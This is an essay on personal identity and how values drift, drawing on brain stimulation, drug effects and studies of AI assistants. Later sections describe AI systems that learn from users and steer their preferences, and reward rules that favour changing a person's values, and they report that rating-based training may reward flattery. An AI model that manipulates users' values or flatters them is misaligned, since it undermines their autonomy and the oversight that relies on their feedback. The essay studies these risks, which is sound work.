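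The same person can continue with or without her values, and so can a successor who is someone else.

| | Values continue | Values do not continue |
|---|---|---|
| **Same person** | Ruth forgets most of her twenties after a head injury, but still treats strays for free because she hates to see them suffer | The Russian asks for his estates back |
| **Someone else** | Ruth's former apprentice takes over the practice and treats strays for free, for Ruth's reasons | A chain buys the practice and stops treating strays |

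The apprentice isn't Ruth, however closely their values match, and the Russian is still himself after losing his values. Shared values are therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for being the same person, but they could still be part of what matters in survival.

Suppose Ruth has to choose between two futures. In one she lives on but comes to despise sentimental people who treat strays for free. In the other she dies and the apprentice takes over. If a doctor told her that the hard-hearted future Ruth would suffer a painful illness, she would dread it. She would be sorry to hear the same about the apprentice, but she wouldn't dread that pain as her own. Yet she would trust the apprentice, not her future self, to look after the strays. So Ruth cares both about what she will experience and about what will happen to the things she values, and she can lose either one without the other. Relation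 R combines memories, intentions and lasting values, which makes this easy to miss. Parfit might say that her special dread would weaken if she gave up the intuitive view of identity. Perhaps it would, but she would still have to decide how much of her character to give up for a longer life.

### What makes someone seem a different person

Psychologists have tested which changes make people think someone is no longer the same person. *Me, My (Moral) Self, and I* describes studies from 2005 and 2010 in which people read about a man called Jim whose brain is transplanted into a new body. They were more willing to say the recipient was still Jim if he kept Jim's memories. Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, adapted the story to compare several kinds of loss. They gave each of 148 Americans one of five versions and asked how far they agreed the recipient was still Jim,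 from 1 for complete agreement to 7 for complete disagreement.

| What Jim lost | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| Ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| Desires | 3.7 |
| Moral conscience | 4.8 |

The loss of Jim's conscience had the largest effect and was the only loss that moved the average past the neutral point of 4. It did so by less than one point, which does not show general agreement that Jim was gone.

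In the second experiment, 209 people rated how much a pill would change someone if it permanently removed a single trait. The average rating was 61 per cent for moral traits, 52 for personality, 40 for desires, 39 for memories and 38 for perception. Ratings for memories depended heavily on the kind of memory, with 22 per cent for forgetting time spent commuting and 53 for forgetting cherished time with parents. In another experiment, 118 people judged which of two traits would be more likely to survive reincarnation. They chose honesty in 89 per cent of the trials that included it and messiness in 6 per cent, and they chose every moral trait more often than any non-moral one, including intelligence.

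Thought experiments about pills and reincarnation are poor guides to how people react when someone they love changes, so Strohminger and Nichols (2015), in *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, surveyed 248 people, most of them spouses or partners of patients with one of three diseases. Frontotemporal dementia often damages moral behaviour, Alzheimer's disease mainly damages memory, and ALS mainly affects movement. Respondents rated how far the patient was "still the same person underneath" on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.2 for ALS patients, 3.4 for Alzheimer's patients and 3.0 for those with frontotemporal dementia. On a combined measure of identity change, frontotemporal dementia differed from ALS by 1.54 standard deviations, a very large difference, and from Alzheimer's by a more modest 0.45. The three diseases disrupted daily life about equally, so overall severity can't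 easily explain the pattern.

Strohminger and Nichols then estimated the effect of each symptom while holding the others constant. Moral change was by far the best predictor of identity change, with a standardised coefficient of 0.73. Language loss had a small effect (0.15), and memory loss had no measurable effect. But each respondent judged both the patient's morals and identity. A wife who feels that her husband has become a stranger may rate his character more harshly for that reason. The respondents were also volunteers from online support groups, who may not be typical of relatives in general.

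The results could also depend on whether the change is for the worse. In 2015 Kevin Tobia gave people versions of the story of Phineas Gage, a railway worker whose character reportedly deteriorated after an iron rod went through his brain. In one version Gage became worse, and in the other he improved. Participants then placed their view on a scale between that of Art, who thought Gage was the same person with different features, and that of Bart, who disagreed. According to *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, these judgements depend on the direction of a change as well as its size, and a change for the worse has a greater effect.

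LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity* explains that Tobia applied the idea to Parfit's Russian by writing a reversed version, in which the young man has anti-socialist ideals and fears losing them. Readers who think the original Russian has become a different man may be partly expressing approval of giving land to peasants. If so, Ruth's friends might be quicker to say she was gone if an implant made her crueller than if it made her kinder, even if she had chosen neither change. But improvements can also count as large changes to a person. In the pill experiment, curing someone of psychopathy scored 74 per cent, higher than any other moral change.

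Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in 2018 that this research confuses identity with similarity. Numerical identity doesn't come in percentages, so someone who says a pill would change a person by 61 per cent probably means the person would become less like their old self. The same doubt applies to the spouses' answers, which may be like the remark that a man has been a different person since his divorce. Tobia's question is better, because Art spells out that a person can change and still be the same person. But participants may still have agreed with Bart as a way of saying that the change was dreadful.

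*The Moral Self and Moral Duties* tries to answer the objection by asking about duties. Participants read about two patients who switch bodies, with a loss of morality or of memories, and then face a dilemma in which one of the patients must die. This is sensible, because people usually owe their duties to a particular person and not to whoever resembles him most. But it may not completely separate identity from similarity. The Russian's wife could be certain that the man asking her to revoke the document was her husband, and still feel that she owed her loyalty to the man he used to be.

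## How changes to the brain change what a person values

Ruth's artificial parts could change her values in at least three ways. They could alter her motivation directly, by acting on the circuits that make some things attractive and others dull. They could alter her abilities, so that she learns different things and revises her values in response. If a new part lets her follow six conversations at once, she may overhear enough to change her opinion of her staff. Or they could alter her concepts, so that it is no longer clear what an old value refers to. Ruth prides herself on using her own judgement, but after years with an implant that ranks her options, she may no longer know what counts as doing so.

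Nearly all the clinical evidence concerns direct changes to motivation, and it comes from brain stimulation and from drugs.

### Mr. B. and Johnny Cash

In deep brain stimulation, a generator under the skin of the chest sends electrical pulses to electrodes in the brain. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes Mr. B., who had suffered from obsessive-compulsive disorder for 46 years. In 2006 surgeons placed electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, a region that helps to process reward. Within six months, with the help of behavioural therapy, his score on a standard symptom scale fell from 33 (extremely severe) to 8 (mild). He felt calm and confident, and began calling himself "Mr. B. II".

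Mr. B. had never cared much about music, and his taste had stayed the same for decades. He liked the Rolling Stones best, then the Beatles and Dutch-language songs. About half a year after the operation, he heard "Ring of Fire" on the radio and was deeply moved. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else. But whenever the stimulators ran down or went off by accident, he returned to his old favourites and ignored Cash without realising it.

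The timing is good evidence that the preference depended on stimulation, but it is less clear how. Mantione and colleagues suggest that stimulation may have changed the way the patient's brain responds to rhythm and tone, or that Cash's songs suited his new confidence. If his anxiety came back whenever the battery ran down, the anxiety might have brought back his old taste. This is also a single case, and nobody planned the periods without stimulation or hid from him whether the device was on. The electrodes carried no information about Johnny Cash, so he might have become devoted to another singer if the radio had played something else that day.

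### How often stimulation changes people

Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, estimate that surgeons have implanted at least 300,000 deep brain stimulation devices, so a few striking cases are weak evidence about the typical patient. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen (2018), in *Deflating the “DBS causes personality changes” bubble*, searched more than 1,535 articles and argued that ethicists had built a large literature on very little evidence. Only 12.5 per cent of the first-hand studies they found significantly supported a link between stimulation and changes in personality or identity, and the studies that investigated such changes had no control groups. The literature is still mostly argument. Of the 77 papers in *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders*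 (2025), 65 are reviews or opinion pieces, ten are interview studies and two contain quantitative data.

Gilbert and his colleagues also suggest that some changes are indirect. A patient who suddenly recovers may struggle to fit back into family life, or may show psychiatric symptoms that the disease had hidden. Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, agree that changes are relatively rare, but doubt that better trials would always reveal their cause. A patient might recover and change when the stimulator is on, then lose both effects when it is off. The stimulation could have changed him directly, or his recovery could have. To separate the two, researchers would need patients who had recovered equally well without stimulation, but few exist because stimulation is usually a last resort. Pugh and colleagues think the cause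 matters less than whether the change is morally important.

For Ruth, the cause does matter, because an indirect change in values may result from a change in abilities. Sremic, Krsek and Baticic (2025), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, describe a "burden of normality" in Parkinson's patients who find it hard to adjust when they can suddenly do things they had long been unable to do. A man who no longer needs his wife to dress him may come to want a different marriage, even if the electrodes affected only his movements. But these patients regain old abilities, and people who gain new ones might react differently.

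The most informative study is Merner, Frazier and colleagues' *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), which followed 49 people with Parkinson's disease. Before surgery, each patient named the three personal characteristics they most feared losing. Patients and their care partners, mostly spouses, rated how strongly the patient showed each characteristic before surgery and twice in the following year. At six months, 27 patients had changed by at least one standard deviation on at least one characteristic. Of their 43 changes, 38 were increases, and only four of the 49 patients (8 per cent) reported a loss. The care partners' ratings gave almost the same totals.

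This is reassuring, particularly because the care partners had not had the surgery themselves. But there was no comparison group without surgery, and the disease itself can alter mood and personality, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* (2019) emphasises. The counts also include only characteristics that the patients had named beforehand, so they would not have recorded a new passion for gambling in a kind man who stayed kind. Sremic and colleagues cite a less reassuring study in which 22 per cent of patients and 44 per cent of caregivers noticed changes in mood and personality.

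### Gambling, shopping and sex

The evidence from drugs is stronger. Dopamine agonists, which activate the brain's dopamine receptors, are a common treatment for Parkinson's disease. Some patients who take them begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. *Clinical aspects of impulsive-compulsive behaviors under dopaminergic treatment* (Wolfschlag, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 349 studies of dopamine drugs, mostly in people with Parkinson's. Most estimates of the share of patients who develop such behaviour fall between 15 and 35 per cent, but they range from about 6 per cent in East Asian groups to over 50 per cent elsewhere. The median estimates are 7.9 per cent for hypersexuality, 7.2 per cent for compulsive shopping and 3.9 per cent for pathological gambling.

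Patients who don't take agonists sometimes have these problems too. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found them in 15.4 per cent of 253 Parkinson's patients who took agonists and 6.9 per cent of 217 who didn't. The rate also depends on how long researchers follow patients. *Evaluating impulse control disorders in people with Parkinson’s disease* (2026) cites one study in which 17 per cent of patients on agonists had impaired impulse control, and another in which more than half had a period of it within five years.

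Parkinson's disease cannot be the whole explanation, because impulse-control disorders are also more common in people who take agonists for tumours of the pituitary gland. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on impulse-control disorders* (2026) found that the odds of such a disorder were 2.39 times as high in pituitary patients who took the drugs as in people who didn't. Those studies were observational, but the behaviour often stops when doctors reduce or withdraw the drug. Together these findings leave little doubt that the drugs are responsible.

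The drugs may change what people do without changing their values. A man who gambles away his savings and hates himself for it has lost some control over his actions but may value the same things as before. Other patients may not think anything is wrong. In a Swiss study that Wolfschlag and colleagues cite, relatives reported hypersexuality in 55 per cent of patients, while only 17 per cent of patients reported it themselves. Some were probably too embarrassed to report it. But if others had come to see their behaviour as reasonable, their values had changed along with their desires, and asking them whether they had a problem would not have revealed the change.

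### Stimulators that respond to the brain

A conventional brain stimulator delivers the same pulses all day. A closed-loop stimulator records brain activity and adjusts its pulses in response. Those pulses change the activity it records next, so the brain and the device are coupled in a simple way. Doctors have been able to use one for Parkinson's disease in ordinary practice since January 2025. It tracks a brain rhythm related to the severity of movement symptoms and is meant to improve movement.

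Researchers have also used closed-loop stimulation to influence choices. Fleeting and colleagues describe an experiment by Valerie Voon's team in which nine Parkinson's patients played a betting card game. A device stimulated the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, for one second whenever a certain rhythm there rose about two standard deviations above its resting level. The patients avoided risk more with stimulation than without it. *Modeling impulsivity and risk aversion in the subthalamic nucleus* (2024) reports a similar effect in 15 patients who received brief stimulation. However, stimulating this region can also make people more impulsive in other ways.

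Mr. B.'s wife could have told from the music whether his stimulator was on. A device that acted for one second whenever a bet looked tempting would be much harder to detect, and its owner might think she was just a cautious person. Somebody also has to decide which brain states the device should correct. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses a fictional patient whose device treats her depression automatically. The device might treat her appropriate sadness at a funeral as a symptom. Richter doubts that engineers can easily prevent this, because ordinary sadness and clinical depression are hard to tell apart even from brain activity.

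One remedy is for the device to alert the patient and let her decide whether to start the stimulation. But Sremic and colleagues discuss a Dutch patient who became euphoric and manic after deep brain stimulation. With such a device, he might have kept asking for more stimulation.

### When an old value no longer fits the world

de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, studied how a change of concepts can unsettle a goal. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. If its goal refers to things in that model and it then adopts a better model, the goal may no longer be well defined. For example, an agent might aim to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that doesn't mention atoms, it has to work out what its goal now means.

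de Blanc proposes translating each state in the new model into states in the old one, and then applying the old goal. If U gives the value of each old state and φ is the translation, the value of a new state s is

U′(s) = U(φ(s))

When a new state could correspond to several old ones, φ assigns a probability to each old state, and the agent takes the average. A computer searches for the translation that comes closest to letting each model reproduce the other's predictions.

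In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand on the one at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five squares. The best translation de Blanc's program found gives the new right-hand square a value of 1 and every other square 0, as most people would expect. If the agent had instead wanted to stand one square from the right-hand end, the same translation would give the fourth square a value of 1 and the middle square about 0.5, because the middle square corresponds partly to the agent's old target and partly to the square before it. The old target was one step from the right-hand end and two steps from the left-hand end. In the new corridor, those descriptions fit different squares, the fourth and the middle one, and the old goal doesn't specify which description matters.

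Ruth's pride in using her own judgement could run into the same difficulty. Before the implant, the judgements she made inside her own head also reflected what she cared about. Now a judgement can have one of these features without the other, and her old value doesn't determine which one she was proud of. If she picks one, she may sincerely believe that her values haven't changed. De Blanc notes that people face such crises too, and calls for research into how they deal with them. His method is ad hoc and works only for very small models. It also looks for a translation that preserves predictions, which may not preserve what the agent cared about.

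### How small changes add up

Suppose a clinic asks Ruth to score a thousand things by how much she cares about them, and repeats the test after every adjustment to her implant. Each set of scores correlates at 0.99 with the one before, so no single adjustment looks alarming. If every adjustment keeps the same proportion of the previous pattern and adds a random change unrelated to anything earlier, the correlations multiply. After 100 adjustments, the correlation with her original scores is

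0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Her original scores would then account for only about 13 per cent of the variation in her latest ones. If each step correlated at 0.999 instead of 0.99, the correlation after 100 steps would be about 0.90, and it would fall to a half after nearly 700 steps rather than 69. A difference too small for most questionnaires to detect could therefore determine whether Ruth's values last.

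These step sizes are invented, and a correlation can miss important changes. For example, if Ruth came to care half as much about everything, the correlation would still be perfect.

The result also depends on whether anything pulls her back. Take a single value, such as how strongly she objects to selling the practice to a chain, and let x be its distance from where it started. In a random walk, each step adds a random change that averages zero, has a standard deviation of 1 and doesn't depend on earlier changes. After 100 steps, the standard deviation of x is √100, or 10. Now suppose that before each random change, something pulls her a tenth of the way back to her starting point:

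x′ = 0.9x + noise

The variance settles at 1/(1 − 0.9²), or about 5.3, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.3 however many steps follow. If the random changes follow a bell curve, Ruth has roughly a one in three chance of ending up more than 10 units from her starting point in the random walk, and less than a one in 50,000 chance with the pull.

A sister who objects, a professional code or an old diary might supply such a pull, but only if its source stays fixed. If Ruth's friends change along with her, or she reinterprets the diary to suit her new opinions, she could drift as far as she would without it. A constant push would move her further than random change. If every step moved her one unit in the same direction, as an AI's suggestions might, she would be 100 units away after 100 steps.

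### Why approving each step is not enough

Suppose Ruth insists on approving every adjustment and refuses any that would move her more than one unit from her values at the time. She could still end up 100 units from where she began, because each adjustment changes the values by which she judges the next. Dave's monthly operations seemed to add up to survival because identity is transitive, but approval is not transitive. At each age from fifty to sixty-four, Ruth may approve of the woman she will be a year later, even though at fifty she would be horrified by the woman she will be at sixty-five.

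Pugh and colleagues describe a clinical version of this problem. Most drugs wear off, so patients often decide whether to take the next dose when the effects of the last one have weakened. But deep brain stimulation is often continuous, so patients usually decide whether to continue while the device is influencing them. What they want during stimulation may conflict with what they want over the long term without it.

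A better safeguard is to compare each stage with the original as well as with the stage before. Merner's patients did something like this when they named their characteristics before surgery. Ruth could also refuse any adjustment that would take her more than 10 units from her values at fifty, which would limit the total change from many small steps. But she would be relying on her judgment at fifty to assess everything she might learn later, and some of what she believed at fifty was probably wrong.

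### Growth and corruption

Growing up works in much the same way. An eight-year-old who wants to live with her parents forever and thinks kissing is disgusting may be appalled to hear what she will want at twenty-five. Her values change in small steps, and she judges each change using values shaped by the earlier ones. Few people conclude that growing up corrupts a person's values. So something hasn't necessarily gone wrong just because someone's values have changed a great deal, or because the person who approved the changes had already been altered by earlier ones.

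Perhaps the difference is that a child's values change because she learns things, whereas an implant changes them without giving her a reason. That would explain why Mr. B.'s case seems odd. He could say what he liked about Johnny Cash, including the raw, low voice, but the voice was the same when the implant's battery was flat and he lost interest in the music. However, puberty also acts directly on motivation, and people don't reason their way into sexual desire. An adolescent can still weigh a new desire against the other things she cares about and decide what place to give it.

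Richter considers it a warning sign when a patient starts to choose goals that she cannot understand and that don't fit her earlier choices or plans. He also worries about devices that change a patient's goals in ways she can't assess, challenge or interrupt. Requiring new goals to fit earlier plans seems too strict, since it would count against many religious conversions. The ability to challenge a change is a more promising test, but a device could weaken the patient's wish to challenge it. Sremic and colleagues discuss a test based on how people acquired their values, which treats values as inauthentic if someone imposed them and denied the person reasonable alternatives. That test would rule out values imposed by a manipulative clinic, but not values changed by an accidental side effect.

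Other writers look at whether a change relieves an illness. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* (2023) points out that a personality change may be an unwanted side effect in someone with a movement disorder but part of recovery in someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder. According to *Shaping the Future of Psychiatric Neurosurgery* (2025), psychiatric patients often say after surgery that they feel like themselves again. This is a useful sign when the patient or her family can remember her being well, but less useful for enhancement, where there is no earlier healthy state to return to. The experiments on moral change and identity also suggest that observers may call a change growth merely because they approve of it.

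None of these marks is decisive, but they suggest some questions about Ruth's sale of the practice. Can she give reasons for it, and would she reconsider if they turned out to be false? Did she have time to weigh any new desires before the next adjustment? Her doctors could also switch off the part of the implant that steadies her moods and ask her again. If she still wanted to sell, that would be some evidence that the decision didn't depend on the stimulation. If she changed her mind, the result would be harder to interpret, because her moods were bad before the implant and a depressed Ruth might not be a better judge of what she values.

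## When the AI learns from the person it is changing

A steady push moves a person's values further than random drift does, and an AI that learns from its user can supply one without anyone having planned it. Ruth's adviser might do it like this:

1. It infers what she wants from what she does. This month she watched four films and put off two dinners with her sister.
2. It acts on the inference by suggesting films on her free evenings.
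3. The suggestions change her. She enjoys films more as she learns about them, and gets out of the habit of ringing her sister.
4. Her new habits become the data for the next inference.

After a year, the adviser's records accurately describe a woman who loves films and rarely sees her family. But nobody could tell from them whether the adviser discovered this preference or produced it.

### Two learners in one loop

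Brain-computer interfaces involve a simpler version of this loop. The user learns to produce signals that the decoder, a program that turns neural signals into outputs such as cursor movement, handles well, while the decoder adjusts to the user's signals. According to *From Neurons to Conversation* (2026), a review of speech interfaces, the two usually adapt together, which can speed up learning but can also make the loop unstable. *Neural Plasticity in Sensorimotor Brain–Machine Interfaces* describes models in which the loop becomes unstable when the user and the decoder learn at badly matched rates. Each keeps correcting for what the other was doing a moment ago.

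A decoder that learns from its user can also steer the user's behaviour. Maneeshika Madduri and colleagues at the University of Washington recorded muscle signals from people's forearms as they moved a cursor towards a target, and modelled user and decoder as players in a cooperative game. The decoder's settings affected people's behaviour as well as their performance. Sam Burden, one of the team's leaders, suggests in Gillam (2026), *UW research team applies game theory to create a new framework*, that a rehabilitation device could draw out movements that are hard to teach by instruction.

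It is harder to say how the user herself has changed. For each of a series of time periods, Madduri's team fitted a straight line relating what was on the screen to what the muscles did, and used it to estimate how the person controlled the cursor. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) proves that a user who never changes and a user who keeps changing can produce the same series of estimates. The estimates can also change when the user does not. Suppose someone pushes less hard, relative to the distance, when the cursor is far from the target. If the decoder improves and the cursor stays close, the fitted line gets steeper, even though she responds to each distance as before. Waggoner proposes adding small random changes to the decoder so that experimenters can separate the user's responses from the situations the loop creates.

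In these experiments, everyone knows what the user is trying to do because the target is on the screen. *Guiding functional reorganization of motor redundancy using a body-machine interface* notes that adapting a decoder may not be feasible when the user's goal is unclear. Ruth's adviser always faces this problem, because its main evidence of what she wants is her behaviour, which it is changing.

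### Whose values score the result

Engineers usually train an AI to maximise a total reward, and assume that what counts as rewarding stays fixed. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) drop that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their model, the reward depends on the person's "cognitive state", θ, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world, so someone has to choose which θ to use when calculating the reward.

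Suppose Ruth values a good evening with her sister at 1 and a good film at 0.6. Her sister often cancels, so the adviser can deliver the evening only 70 per cent of the time, but it can deliver the film 95 per cent of the time. The evening has the higher expected value, 0.70 compared with 0.57. Now suppose that one week of films would permanently raise the value she puts on a film to 1, without changing the value she puts on an evening with her sister. By her new values, the film would have an expected value of 0.95, and the evening would still have 0.70.

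Number the weeks from 0, and let θₜ be the values Ruth holds at the start of week t. Over ten weeks, with one evening a week, the totals are:

| Values that score each week | Sister every week | Films every week | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (θ₀) | 7.0 | 5.7 | Sister |
| Current (θₜ) | 7.0 | 9.12 | Films |
| Final (θ₁₀) | 7.0 | 9.5 | Films |

The initial rule forbids the shift, and the other two reward it. Under the current rule, the shift would lower the score over a single week, because Ruth still values a film at only 0.6 in the first week. It raises the score from the second week on (1.52 against 1.40). Under the final rule, it would raise the score even over one week, because the changed Ruth also scores the evenings she had before she changed.

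Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for the current rule. An AI that plans far enough ahead will change a person's values if there are two possible sets of values, the change is irreversible, and the long-run average reward after it is higher than any plan could achieve without it. They think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time roughly follow the current rule. Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which is closer to the final rule and may reward flattery for the same reason.

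Scoring by initial values has two faults. First, it can lock people in. If Ruth came to love films for her own reasons, the adviser would still arrange dinners. If someone had manipulated her before she bought the adviser, it would preserve the effects of that manipulation. Second, it can change people. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate a poet's life. An AI that scored everything by his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there after he had stopped wanting it.

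Carroll and colleagues consider five other rules. One scores the AI by the values the person would have developed without it, and another forbids any departure from that path. A third counts only effects one step ahead. It would protect Ruth's evenings but still favour clickbait, because the reward is immediate and the loss of the user's trust comes later. A fourth treats one set of values as correct, but somebody has to choose that set.

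The most cautious rule allows a plan only if it is at least as good as the AI doing nothing, judged by every set of values the person might come to hold. In Ruth's case, the result depends on what would happen if the AI did nothing. If she would otherwise spend the evenings on nothing she values, the films pass, because they score 0.57 rather than zero even by her old values. If she would have had a good evening with her sister 60 per cent of the time without the AI's help, they fail. Carroll and colleagues worry that in many situations only inaction would pass. They find that none of the eight rules avoids both bad influence and excessive caution.

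The numbers would be the same if Y were playing the piano and the adviser were a good teacher. But the adviser made Ruth fonder of films because films are easy to supply. This seems wrong because being easy to supply gives her no reason to like them.

### Assistants with opinions

Most experiments have tested only the third step of the loop. Researchers gave people an assistant that had a fixed bias and did not learn from them, and measured whether the people changed.

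Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text favouring one side. Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, reports that these people were twice as likely as unassisted writers to produce a paragraph that agreed with the assistant. Their answers to a later survey also moved towards the assistant's view.

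Members of the same group, led by Sterling Williams-Ceci, ran two follow-up experiments, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. On a five-point scale, those whose assistant favoured the tests ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of its suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list had less effect. In the second, which involved 1,097 people and four other topics, the researchers recorded everyone's opinions weeks beforehand. The assisted writers' opinions again shifted, while the control group's did not. Most of those who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced. The researchers did not measure whether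 the shift lasted.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) looked for the mechanism in 19 interviews and the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. The suggestions appeared when a writer paused, typically for two seconds, often before she had worked out what she thought. She then judged the suggested idea instead of looking for one of her own. Topics she had seen in suggestions tended to turn up in her essay, even after the researchers accounted for text she had accepted directly. The writers felt in full control because they could always edit the result.

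An assistant can change what people say without taking a side. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), heavy use of a language model increased the proportion of neutral essays by 68.9 per cent. This finding concerns essays, however, and the writers may have held opinions they did not express.

The evidence on moral judgement is more striking but less secure. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 53 people rated the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9 and then discussed them with a chatbot. When the chatbot argued for a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and to 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and to 6.8 two weeks later. Control ratings hardly changed, and people liked both chatbots about equally. Effects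 on how much punishment people wanted were weak and inconsistent.

But the chatbot always pushed low ratings up and high ratings down, and extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people answer twice, so drift may explain some of the change. The control ratings are a poor check on this because they started near the middle. Teng and colleagues say further analyses ruled drift out. Only 47 people took part in the follow-up, and only 26 were in the comparison that included stricter judgements, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

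Some studies have found little or no effect. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), telling people which country a model came from made no difference to how far it moved their attitudes. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which students who used a German-language assistant showed no gender bias in their writing, but the assistant's suggestions weren't significantly biased either. In another study it cites, writers kept to gender stereotypes even though the model suggested words that went against them.

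Personalisation may matter less than one would expect. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about relationships every day for five days. Some chatbots had access to earlier conversations or a profile of the user, and others had neither. How close people felt to the AI and how competent they found it changed mainly with repeated use, whichever version they had. Because everyone talked to an AI, the study can't show how people would have changed without one.

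### A million and a half conversations

Experiments show what an assistant can do when researchers design it to persuade, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in *Who's in Charge?*. They ran automated classifiers on 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. (Two of the four authors work at Anthropic.) The researchers searched for conversations that might leave a user with false beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgements or personal decisions to Claude.

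Severe risks were rare. The most common, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software. The classifiers' ratings were usually within one level of a human rater's, a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, or roughly 720, users had apparently adopted false beliefs. In 0.018 per cent, or about 270, they had acted in ways that seemed to go against their own values, for example by sending a message the AI had drafted and immediately regretting it. They found no case in which a user's value judgements had been distorted, but their method could have missed such cases because it depended on signs in the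 same conversation, such as regret, which a user who had fully adopted the AI's values would not feel.

Users' ratings are more worrying. In a separate sample of over 500,000 rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those in which users had adopted false beliefs. Users gave lower ratings when their actions or value judgements had been distorted, probably because they had noticed. A company that trained its AI on such ratings would therefore discourage the harms that users recognise but encourage some that they don't. This is a practical example of the final rule's fault.

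Companies don't train on raw ratings alone. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that scores possible answers during training, on 360 invented conversations. Choosing the answers it scored highest didn't much change how common disempowering replies were, so on these examples the model neither caused the feedback loop nor corrected it.

### Influence that never stops

Everyone in the experiments could stop using the AI by finishing the essay or closing the chat. Ruth's implant ranks her options while she is still thinking, without waiting for a two-second pause. Rejecting its suggestions might not protect her, since doing so did not seem to protect the writers who accepted none. Williams-Ceci's team could detect a shift because they had opinions to compare, but nobody can make that comparison for Ruth unless someone recorded her opinions before the surgery and keeps asking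 about them.

Researchers have tested warnings, with conflicting results. In the second experiment in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci's team told some people about the assistant's bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards. The team concluded that neither reduced the shift. But Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, found that a short warning cut the effect of a persuasive chatbot by 48 per cent across two experiments with 3,208 people. The warning said that AI models can be instructed to persuade and may present evidence selectively. Telling people which side the chatbot would take added no detectable benefit.

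The difference may be that a chatbot argues with its user, who can treat it as an opponent once she knows what it is doing, while an autocomplete suggestion arrives in the middle of her own sentence. If so, warnings would probably help Ruth least, because her implant is more like autocomplete than a chatbot. Even the successful warning left about half the effect, and Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes only right after the conversation. Nobody knows whether a warning still works after a person has seen it every day for a year.

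Other safeguards are still proposals. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) would limit how far an AI may shift a person's preferences, both in total and in any one step. It measures the shift against how her preferences would have developed under some baseline policy, which leaves her free to change in ways she would have anyway. But that development can only be estimated, and a poor estimate would make the limit unreliable.

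Waggoner's random changes might help with the estimate. An implant could occasionally shuffle its ranking of Ruth's options and record whether she still chose the first option. If she did, the order was driving her choices, and the implant should stop treating them as evidence of what she wants. The drawback is that some shuffled rankings would put a bad option first, and Ruth might take it.

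## Memory that an AI stores and selects

Ruth's AI adviser holds years of her conversations, so it is the obvious place to look for a record of her opinions before the implant, but an AI's memory of a person is selective. Ruth also relies on that memory to remind her what she decided last spring or why she and her sister fell out, so a poor selection could change what she believes about her own past. According to one well-known theory, that would change part of who she is.

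### The story a person lives by

Narrative identity is the idea that a person's self consists of the life story they tell and live by. The philosopher Marya Schechtman developed the best-known version in the 1990s. It mainly addresses the question of when an event, a memory or a body part belongs to someone's genuine self. *Embodiment, Relationships, and Sexuality* calls this the characterisation question. Ruth can have a life story without reciting it. When a farmer rings at midnight, she understands the call in light of thirty years of such calls and her plans to retire.

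Schechtman places two constraints on a person's story. The articulation constraint requires the person to be able to explain parts of it, such as why she became a vet, when there is reason to. The reality constraint requires the story to fit basic facts about the world, such as that nobody lives for 300 years or gets from Chicago to Paris in under four seconds.

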